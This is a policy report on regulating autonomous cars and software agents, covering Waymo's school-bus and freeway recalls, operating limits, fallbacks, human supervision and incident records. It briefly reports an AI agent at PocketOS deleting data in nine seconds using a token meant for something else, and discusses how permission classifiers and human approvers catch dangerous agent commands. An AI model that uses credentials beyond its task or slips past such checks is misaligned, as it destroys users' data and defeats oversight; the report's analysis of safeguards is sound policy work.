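Under American road law, car makers certify their own vehicles, so there is no approval to attach such a plan to. A state could require a plan as part of its driverless permit, or NHTSA could make one a condition of an exemption.

For a software agent built on a supplier's model, the change plan could name the model version the company tested and forbid automatic switching to a newer one. Before each switch, the company could rerun a fixed set of tasks, including some that give the agent a known opportunity to misbehave, such as by using an access token left within its reach.

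### Update rules for vehicles and machinery

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to road vehicles. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle models since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer records which software versions it affects, checks that the vehicle can install it safely, and assesses whether it alters anything an authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the existing approval or a new one.

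A regulator can demand these records to find out which version a car was running on a given day. The rule should also prevent failed installations and unapproved changes to approved functions. But it relies on the manufacturer to recognise what an update will affect. If nobody at Waymo expected the August 2025 release to change how the cars treated school buses, the company would have missed the change even in an honest assessment under the UN rule.

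The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers products such as factory robots, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. An outside body will have to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and area of movement, and it must record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a model that doesn't change after training is not covered.

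It also gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who later makes a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, if that change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protection. Planned changes are exempt, as they are under an FDA plan, but here the manufacturer does not have to agree a pass mark for them with a regulator. Again, no study links either European rule to fewer accidents.

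### The school bus repair

Waymo's repair of the software that governs how its cars behave around school buses is a useful case for working out what a rule on software changes needs to contain. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the event that prompted its investigation, which happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car approached a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of it. It passed the bus's crossing arm close to children who were getting off, turned left, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

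On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA mentions "successful validation" but gives no test scenarios, number of trials or pass mark. On 24 November, a week after the last car received the correction, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking the company whether a fix existed (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, too late for the agency to use it to question the change beforehand.

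Waymo said it believed the updates had made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), but the statement included no figures. The Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo reported in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cars involved may not yet have received the correction, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. That delay cannot explain the violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists, or another on 25 March 2026, which Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally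 passing an Austin* reports.

The recall probably addressed only one of several causes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the January case from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The car stopped correctly, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's correction, which stopped the software from prioritizing a clear path for the bus over waiting for it, would not have helped here.

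Other evidence supports this. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the Atlanta cases began in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo identified as the cause. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* reports that the Atlanta and Austin districts knew of 26 violations between them by 5 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. Some of the other 14 violations may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew about, but a regulator should have asked the company to explain all 14 before accepting the repair as complete.

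NHTSA opened a review of the repair, called a recall query, on 6 November 2026. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it counted happened after 17 November 2025, but the total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The finding proves that the repair did not end the violations, but a repair can substantially reduce a problem even if most of the incidents come after it. Suppose the cars meet 4,000 stopped buses each school week and make 12 illegal passes in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 18 in the 36 weeks after it. Then 60% of the passes came after the repair, yet the rate fell by more than 60%, from 3.3 to 1.25 per 10,000 encounters. At the earlier rate, there would have been 48 passes after the repair. Nobody can tell how close this example is to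 the truth without the real number of encounters.

### What a change rule should have required

Before releasing the repair, Waymo should have had to pass a held-out set of scenarios that its engineers had not used to develop the software. Each test should have run until the bus pulled in its stop arm. The faulty cars often stopped correctly and then moved off, so they would have passed a test that ended when they stopped. The set should have included the side-street approach from Atlanta, buses from several manufacturers, and wide roads where other drivers ignore the bus. The tests should also have included the remote workers, because some of the cars' decisions depended on them.

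The test set must be large or concentrate on difficult encounters. At 4,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations between late September and mid-November amount to about one per 2,300 encounters. A tester would need about 7,000 randomly chosen ordinary encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour session with two cars. If each car had met a bus every five minutes, the session would have produced 96 encounters. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the cars fail less than about 3% of the time. Waymo described the session to FOX 7 Austin as data collection, which is a better use for it than testing.

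The second requirement is a count of exposures, in this case every stopped school bus the cars meet. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief told a local television station its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle and the measures and criteria it used to judge safety (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A change rule would have required Waymo to provide this information before releasing the repair, with weekly updates afterwards.

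Waymo should also have had to state in advance what would count as success. Suppose the target was fewer than one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters. NTSB's notice mentions a further Austin case on 14 January, so there were at least five passes in roughly the first six school weeks after the repair. Whether five is too many depends on the number of encounters:

| Encounters a week | Total by 14 January | Passes expected at one in 10,000 | Chance of five or more at that rate |
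|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| 4,000 | 24,000 | 2.4 | 10% |
| 8,000 | 48,000 | 4.8 | 52% |

At 2,000 encounters a week, a regulator could have concluded by mid-January that the repair had missed its target, ten months before NHTSA opened its query. At 8,000 a week, five passes would be about what the target allows. These cases are from Austin alone, so the full record can only be worse. At 4,000 a week, Waymo would have needed about eight school weeks with no passes, or twelve with one, to show that the repair had met its target.

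Waymo's own standard, a comparison with human drivers, would be workable with better data. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to all vehicles by January, but nobody has published how many vehicles met a stopped bus and waited. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so a regulator could count the vehicles that stop in a sample of the footage. A police official in Austin made a different comparison, noting that about 98% of people cited in the first semester were not cited again. Comparing Waymo with those people treats its whole fleet as one driver. This is unfair in that the fleet meets far more buses than any person does, but it is fairer as a measure of learning because Waymo can correct all of its cars at once.

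The rule also has to specify what happens while the company gathers this evidence. After Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it had identified the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June, nine days after it started releasing the new software, according to its recall report to NHTSA. But it did not accept Austin's request to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. A change rule could have made that school-hours pause the default until the repair met its target. It could also have required Waymo to consider returning to the software it used before 20 August, which did not show the recalled fault, and to explain any decision not to.

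## Operating limits, safe fallback and the power to stop

Operating limits appeal to a regulator with little evidence because they can reduce harm even when nobody knows why a system fails. Keeping autonomous cars away from school buses, for example, prevents illegal passes even if the cause is unknown. Expected harm depends on how often a system meets a danger, how often it then fails, and how bad each failure is. Testing and repair address the failure rate, which is hard to measure, whereas a limit reduces exposure to the danger or the severity of a failure. Capping a car's speed at 25 mph instead of 65 mph cuts its kinetic energy in a crash at top speed by about 85%.

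A cap on mileage also lets the regulator set an upper limit on expected deaths. If a new release has driven n miles without a death, the rule of three puts its death rate below 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. If the new miles resemble the old ones, another m miles would then cause fewer than 3m/n deaths on average. For example, if the regulator allows the release to drive another tenth of its previous mileage, the expected number of deaths is at most 0.3.

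### Stating the limits and noticing when a car leaves them

*Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, requires a company to state its cars' operating domain and certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The company must also list the conditions its cars cannot handle reliably, such as fog or construction zones, and describe how the cars react to them. To add a type of road or remove a listed condition, it needs a new approval, an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 more test miles.

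These duties achieve little if the domain is as broad as Waymo's, which has few exclusions besides widespread snow and ice. In its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), Waymo also reserves the right to set and lift narrower day-to-day limits itself, by hour, weather or road feature, and in practice these limits matter most. The statement does not mention construction zones, although it dates from August and Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones that spring.

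A car also has to detect when it is leaving its domain. It can detect a dirty lens by comparing data from overlapping sensors. Construction zones are harder, because a car that fails to recognise the closure signs can't use them to tell that it has reached a condition it should avoid. A map of planned closures provides a separate check, but it won't show cones that a road crew put out ten minutes ago.

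Making the monitor more sensitive causes false alarms. Suppose it checks conditions ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 1,440 unnecessary fallbacks daily.

### A simpler controller in reserve

Run-time assurance is a way to use a component that engineers cannot fully verify by surrounding it with parts that they can. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard from the standards body ASTM International, describes the arrangement. For a learned autopilot, it could work like this:

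1. The autopilot proposes a command.
2. A safety monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross a set boundary, such as a minimum height.
3. If so, a switch disconnects the autopilot and gives control to a recovery function, such as a simple program that levels the wings and climbs.
4. The switch returns control to the autopilot only under conditions that the engineers have specified.

Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function by conventional methods, so the safety argument does not depend on the learned autopilot. The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since 2014. The aircraft compares its projected path with a terrain map and pulls up if it is about to hit the ground.

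The method is harder to apply to cars. An aircraft can measure its height without a learned component, but a car usually needs one to tell whether a row of cones closes its lane. If the monitor uses the same network as the driving software, it will make the same mistakes. A separate radar could stop the car from hitting a solid object, but it would not recognise an empty lane as closed. A regulator should therefore ask which hazards the monitor can detect without relying on the component it is checking.

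### When stopping is the dangerous choice

California's earlier regulations, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, define the fallback state, or "minimal risk condition", as a low-risk operating condition. This does not necessarily mean an immediate stop.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres a second, on a wet freeway. It reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 99 metres to stop. Its sensors normally detect a stationary object 200 metres away, but spray and dirt suddenly cut this to 60 metres. The car can stop within 60 metres only at about 49 mph or less.

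The monitor takes two seconds to rule out a passing splash. The car then takes another 3.5 seconds to slow gently to 49 mph, at 2 metres per second squared. So for nearly 150 metres, it is going too fast to stop in time for an object it has only just detected. If visibility worsens gradually, the monitor can avoid this by acting before the range falls to 99 metres.

The car now has to choose where to stop. If there is a shoulder 400 metres ahead, the car can reach it in about 18 seconds at 49 mph and still stop for any stationary object it detects on the way. If it stops in its lane instead, a driver approaching at 65 mph might notice it from 100 metres away. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard, they would hit it at about 37 mph. With 1,200 vehicles an hour in that lane and help 15 minutes away, some 300 drivers would have to avoid the car.

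If the sensors fail completely, stopping in the lane is better than driving 400 metres blind to reach the shoulder. Hard braking from 65 mph takes about six seconds and 84 metres. The right fallback also depends on the hazard. Slowing without stopping is reasonable when a sensor is dirty but dangerous when there is deep water ahead, as in Waymo's flooded-road recall.

California requires companies to describe how a self-driving car will stop when it fails, including how it will move a safe distance from active lanes "to the extent practicable". Engineers need a ranked list of fallbacks for each kind of failure, and a regulator could ask companies how many failures in service ended with the car stopped in an active lane.

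### Stopping a system from outside

Some dangers remain after a car's own safety responses have run. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to certify that emergency crews can contact remote staff within 30 seconds, and that those staff can immobilise a car or have it moved. At 65 mph a car travels almost 900 metres in 30 seconds, so a call can help with a stranded car or a faulty software release but is too slow to prevent an imminent crash.

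Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. The company must then order its fleet out within two minutes, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to manual override systems among the new requirements. The regulation itself is weaker because it sets requirements for an override only "if" a car has one.

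Before these rules, officials had to improvise. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that police in Austin learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make the car call for support. During San Francisco's power cut, the mayor could not immediately reach Waymo to ask it to suspend service.

A command to the whole fleet must be designed as carefully as a single car's fallback. If thousands of cars stop where they are, they block the streets, so the command should normally make them refuse new passengers, finish or shorten their trips, and park. The company must also protect the command from intruders, who could otherwise use it to block traffic across a city.

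### Who limited Waymo's freeway driving

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026. The spring events in this table come from the company's amended recall report to NHTSA. For the autumn recalls, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of entries, and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives the dates when Waymo changed its limits. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports the date the DMV gave for its order.

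| Date in 2026 | Event | Change to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles | The restriction stays |
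| 25 June | The software update is nine days old and not yet on every car | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries | Waymo narrows its limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | Waymo adds restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and the DMV bars driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November |
| 17 November | The DMV's order becomes public | Waymo has also paused freeway service in its other markets |
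| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, for closed lanes and for officers directing traffic | Freeways stay off limits while Waymo works on a remedy for closed lanes |

Waymo was quick to impose limits but repeatedly misjudged what would be enough. The changes it made in April did not prevent the entries in May, and the June software did not prevent those in the autumn. The narrower limits of 6 November failed within three days. The company has the best data, so it should be free to restrict its cars without asking anyone. But it also loses business while a limit lasts, which is a good reason for somebody else to check the decision to lift it.

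Outsiders could not have made that check from the recall filings in June. Waymo's first report to NHTSA, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. The fuller description is dated 2 July, a week after the cars began to return.

The DMV acted only after the repair had failed. According to its statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents happened despite "a prior restriction" and corrective actions. The DMV changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways and still allowed the cars on other roads. Waymo can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

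No regulator controls the whole service. The California DMV's order would not prevent Waymo from resuming freeway trips in Phoenix or Miami, because the DMV's authority ends at the state line (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Even within California, the Public Utilities Commission separately reviews Waymo's passenger safety plan when the service expands (CPUC letter, 2026). Waymo, not NHTSA, set the interim freeway limits in both closed-lane recalls.

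California's rules require the DMV to lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies, but they do not specify how much evidence that takes. A quiet period would be a poor test. The published accounts list no entries between 25 June and 1 October, so a regulator who had waited for three months without an incident would have let the cars back just before the problem returned.

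The DMV should count closures instead. Thirteen cars entered closures in the spring, but on only three dates, and cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same site. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied closures without an entry would show that the software fails at fewer than one in 1,000. Test cars with safety drivers would need 75 nights to do this if they met 40 different closures a night. The DMV could then lift the ban in stages, since its rules let it limit the number of cars, restrict their hours or require a person on board.

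### Limits for software agents

A software agent's operating domain consists largely of its permissions. On 27 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, set out ten design tenets for agents' identity and access, including minimal and temporary permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and access that people can revoke. NIST admits that current standards do not meet all ten.

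The PocketOS deletion shows why each of these matters. With minimal permissions, a token for the agent's routine task would have worked only in the staging environment. A temporary token might have expired before the agent found it. If the agent had a separate identity and the storage provider checked that a token belonged to the program using it, the agent could not have used a token meant for something else. A separate identity would also let the company cut off one agent without locking out its staff or its other software.

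Revocation would have come too late at PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds. It would have been far more useful in Anthropic's security tests, where the runs that reached real companies lasted 10 hours or more. To be effective, revocation must also cover any agents that the first agent has started and any credentials it has created.

Software agents also need a safe fallback, because stopping them abruptly can cause harm. If a company cuts off an agent halfway through moving customer records, some records may be duplicated and others lost. The system should either complete the current step or undo it, as ordinary databases can already do for many tasks.

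No current standard satisfies all ten tenets, so a regulator cannot yet require certification against them. But it can require the parts companies can already build, such as expiring credentials and separate accounts. It can test these by giving an agent a token it should not be able to use.

### What limits cost

Every limit makes a system less useful. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeway access could change the routes, length and price of trips in California. An agent with very few permissions may be unable to finish its work, which tempts users to give it broad access and then forget they did. Regulators should therefore check the permissions agents have in actual use, not only the default settings.

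Fallbacks can also shift the danger to other people. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, according to GSMinfo, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A company that reports only crashes would not report any of these incidents.

A limit can also keep a company from gathering the evidence it needs to get the limit lifted, since cars that never use freeways encounter no freeway closures. Waymo says it will keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, though Engadget mentions such tests only outside California. Signs and road layouts vary between states, so the DMV should want some of the evidence to come from California roads. It could get this safely by having people drive on the state's freeways while the software, without controlling the car, records what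 it would have done at each closure.

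## Human supervision

Lawmakers who do not trust an autonomous system often require a person to supervise it. Such a rule is easy to write and makes somebody answerable, but "supervision" covers at least four different jobs:

| Job | What the person must notice | How long they have | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action, such as a coding agent's commands | That one request among many is dangerous | As long as they like, because the agent waits | Whether that action goes ahead |
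| Watching and intervening, as a safety driver does | A hazard the system has missed, often without any warning | A few seconds at most | Steering and braking |
| Taking over on request, in a car that drives itself on some roads | The request, then the traffic around the car | Often about ten seconds | All of the driving, once they are ready |
| Advising from a distance, as remote staff do for driverless taxis | What the cameras show of a scene they have only just joined | Seconds or minutes, while the car may be blocking a road | The answer to a question, or the car's next goal |

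The second and third jobs are easy to confuse. The UN rules on driver assistance, reproduced on EUR-Lex, keep the driver responsible throughout because the system only assists. Only an automated driving system lets the driver stop paying attention, and a driver who is reading cannot be expected to spot hazards unprompted.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee at the wheel to watch the road and intervene. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) gives this account.

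| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 44.7 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
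| 1.2 | 43.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the woman was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The system also would not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limitations, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

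The operator had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

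Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results may be optimistic because Volvo assumed ideal sensors. But in a British laboratory's track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

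About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. It had no formal safety plan and no safety division. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the few checks managers made caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber therefore had good reason to think inattention was a problem with the job and not only with one employee.

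### Why attention fails

The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. According to research the NTSB reviewed, people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails. If a test car needs emergency intervention once every 10,000 hours, a safety driver who works 2,000 hours a year will face an emergency about once every five years.

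In one of the experiments the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people operate a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

Making drivers look at the road is only a partial remedy. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues put drivers on a test track in a highly reliable automated car that they had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Among 76 drivers who had received reminders or instructions about their responsibilities, 21 crashed while looking at the obstacle. They had seen it but expected the car to avoid it.

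People who take over only when asked don't have to watch constantly, but they vary greatly in how quickly they respond. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in non-urgent situations in a simulator and found takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping lets a car begin its own fallback ten seconds after asking the driver to take over, so the slowest drivers would have missed that deadline. They might have responded faster in an emergency, but hurrying can make people drive worse. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave 32 simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle, and those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. Both studies were small, and simulator drivers are not in danger, so regulators should not derive an exact deadline from the results. But the results are a good reason to judge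 takeovers by how well people drive afterwards as well as by how fast they respond.

### Approving a software agent's actions

An agent can wait for a reply, so its supervisor has plenty of time, but the number of requests makes supervision difficult. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe.

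Anthropic also tested carelessness directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a model that checks each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

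Adding human approval to the classifier would have blocked only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be with their own data. The study also supports a product decision that Anthropic had a commercial interest in making. Even so, the gap between the testers and the classifier is too wide for somewhat more careful testers to have closed.

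Many users have stopped approving each action. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Some of them may instead supervise by interrupting the agent. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users let the agent run without approval more often than new users, but also interrupted it more often.

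People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections are probably about quality or taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

### When oversight excuses a bad system

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because an official will check its output, then blame the official when the check fails. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

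A supervisor who catches one failure in seven is better than none if everything else stays the same. At Tempe, however, Uber accepted weaker automatic braking because an operator was there to compensate. Green's objection is therefore strongest where a company treats a supervisor as a reason to leave out another protection, and much weaker where the supervisor is added to a system that is already acceptable.

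Article 14 of the EU AI Act is open to this objection. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, override their output and stop them. It also calls for supervisors to remain aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. But it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, and the drivers in Victor's experiment show how little a warning can achieve. The Act is more specific about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

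The UN rules of June 2026 require a car to confirm that its user is ready before handing over control. The evidence includes contact with the steering wheel and, according to a drafting amendment on GlobalAutoRegs, gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. The drivers who crashed in Victor's experiment were looking at the obstacle, so these signs cannot show that a person understands what to do. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have proposed, also on GlobalAutoRegs, that the car suspend the user's other activities when the handover begins and use its own fallback if there is too little time for a handover. The second change is particularly useful because the car would no longer depend on an unprepared person in an emergency.

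China's standard will require an override that deactivates automated driving, and will require cars with a human backup to monitor whether that person is ready to take over (The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Neither requirement would have been enough at Tempe, where the operator could already disengage the system by touching the controls, and the camera recorded her inattention but nobody acted on it. Monitoring helps only if the car responds when the person is not ready, for example by slowing down.

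### How many remote staff are enough

Driverless taxis have nobody on board to take over, so their supervisors work remotely. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles and each needs two minutes of help every ten hours. That is 2,000 minutes of work every ten hours, enough to occupy 3.3 people on average. Four people would not be enough, because requests bunch together by chance. About two-thirds of requests would have to wait with four people on duty, but only about 2% with eight, according to a standard queueing formula.

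If a power cut made a third of the vehicles call for help at once, eight people would need about 83 minutes to deal with the 333 requests. Answering every call within five minutes would take 111 people, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It would be cheaper to design the cars to need less help during a power cut and to train other employees as a reserve.

An early version of California's SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ignored how often vehicles ask for help. The objection is sound for ordinary days, since the rule would require 333 workers for the example fleet, about 100 times as many as its average workload needs. A fixed ratio also requires the same staffing from companies whose cars need less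 help. But 333 workers would be just enough for the power cut, so basing the requirement on the average request rate would be equally poor.

Lawmakers dropped the ratio from the final law, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The law was signed on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2028. It requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for remote help, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the vehicles off. Taken literally, this rule would require more than 300 people in the example. Communications capacity must cover the largest number of simultaneous sessions that the company's own analysis identifies, so a company that overlooks power cuts can comply with too little capacity. The DMV can renew a permit only if the company certifies that it complies, but the law does not require a drill to check this.

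The law also distinguishes remote drivers, who steer or brake in real time, from remote assistants, who give a vehicle information or a new goal. Only drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The worker in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals was acting as an assistant. A licence might not have prevented that mistake, but the law does not require companies to test assistants' accuracy.

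When remote help for a driverless car fails, someone has to go to the car. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes a car stranded near a grass fire in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to reach and move it. The release also mentions reports that emergency workers waited up to 53 minutes for help from companies during San Francisco's power cut. SB 1246 will require companies to send a local technician immediately when a stranded car blocks traffic or an emergency official asks for one. Cities will be able to seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency response for more than 30 minutes after an official's request.

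The technician rules improved during drafting. In July the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) questioned a rule that contractors must employ at least 50 technicians, since a smaller towing company might be closer. The final law also accepts contractors who use towing companies already working with the police or transport agencies. Companies must report response times every quarter. The DMV will publish summaries for each company, which should show whether technicians arrive quickly enough.

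### When to require a supervisor

Human supervision is worth requiring if the supervisor has time to understand the situation and the power to change the outcome. Approving the deletion of a live database can meet both conditions, because the agent can wait an hour if necessary. Watching for a hazard that a car will reach in two seconds usually does not, so a regulator should allow this kind of supervision only in test cars that also have working emergency braking and real-time checks on the driver's attention. When Uber resumed testing, it adopted those attention checks and put a second crew member back in its cars.

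The person should also have few decisions to make and enough information for each. An automatic check could handle routine commands and refer only irreversible ones to a person. Since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, the request should state the consequences as well as the command. A person is less likely to approve a command by reflex if the request includes a plain warning, such as "This will delete all live customer records and their backups," than if it shows only a line of code.

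Companies can test whether supervision works by planting hazards, as Anthropic did. Airports do the same when they insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays. The hazards should arrive unannounced and late in a shift, when attention is worst. If a group of supervisors catches all of 30 planted hazards, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its miss rate is below about 10%. Planting hazards regularly may also keep supervisors alert, because they see dangerous cases more often.

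For remote assistants, the company can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue, including scenes of school buses with flashing lights. It should also run surprise drills in which hundreds of cars appear to request help at once. It needs to test safety drivers in a simulator or on a closed track, where a planted hazard cannot hurt anyone.

The company's safety case should then assume that reviewers will catch only the share of dangerous actions they have been shown to catch. If an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a year and its reviewers catch 14% of them, the other protections have to deal with the remaining 86.

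## Recording, reporting and investigating incidents

Some failures will get past the supervisors and every other protection. A regulator can learn from them only if the system records what it did, the company reports what happened, and somebody competent investigates.

Requirements to record, report and investigate incidents are the strongest candidates for an early mandate because they take little work to meet, are easy to reverse and are useful whichever danger turns out to matter most. NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that its crash-reporting order takes about 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, which is about 175 hours each, or a month's work for one employee. But a report comes too late to protect the first victim, and its value to everyone else depends on which incidents trigger it and whether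 the company gives a complete account.

### One crash and its records

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a freeway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph and killed its driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. BlueCruise is a driver-assistance system and not an automated driving system, but NHTSA's order covers both. The NTSB found five sets of records:

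| Record | What it held |
|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals and steering for the last 5 seconds, and whether automatic braking was switched on |
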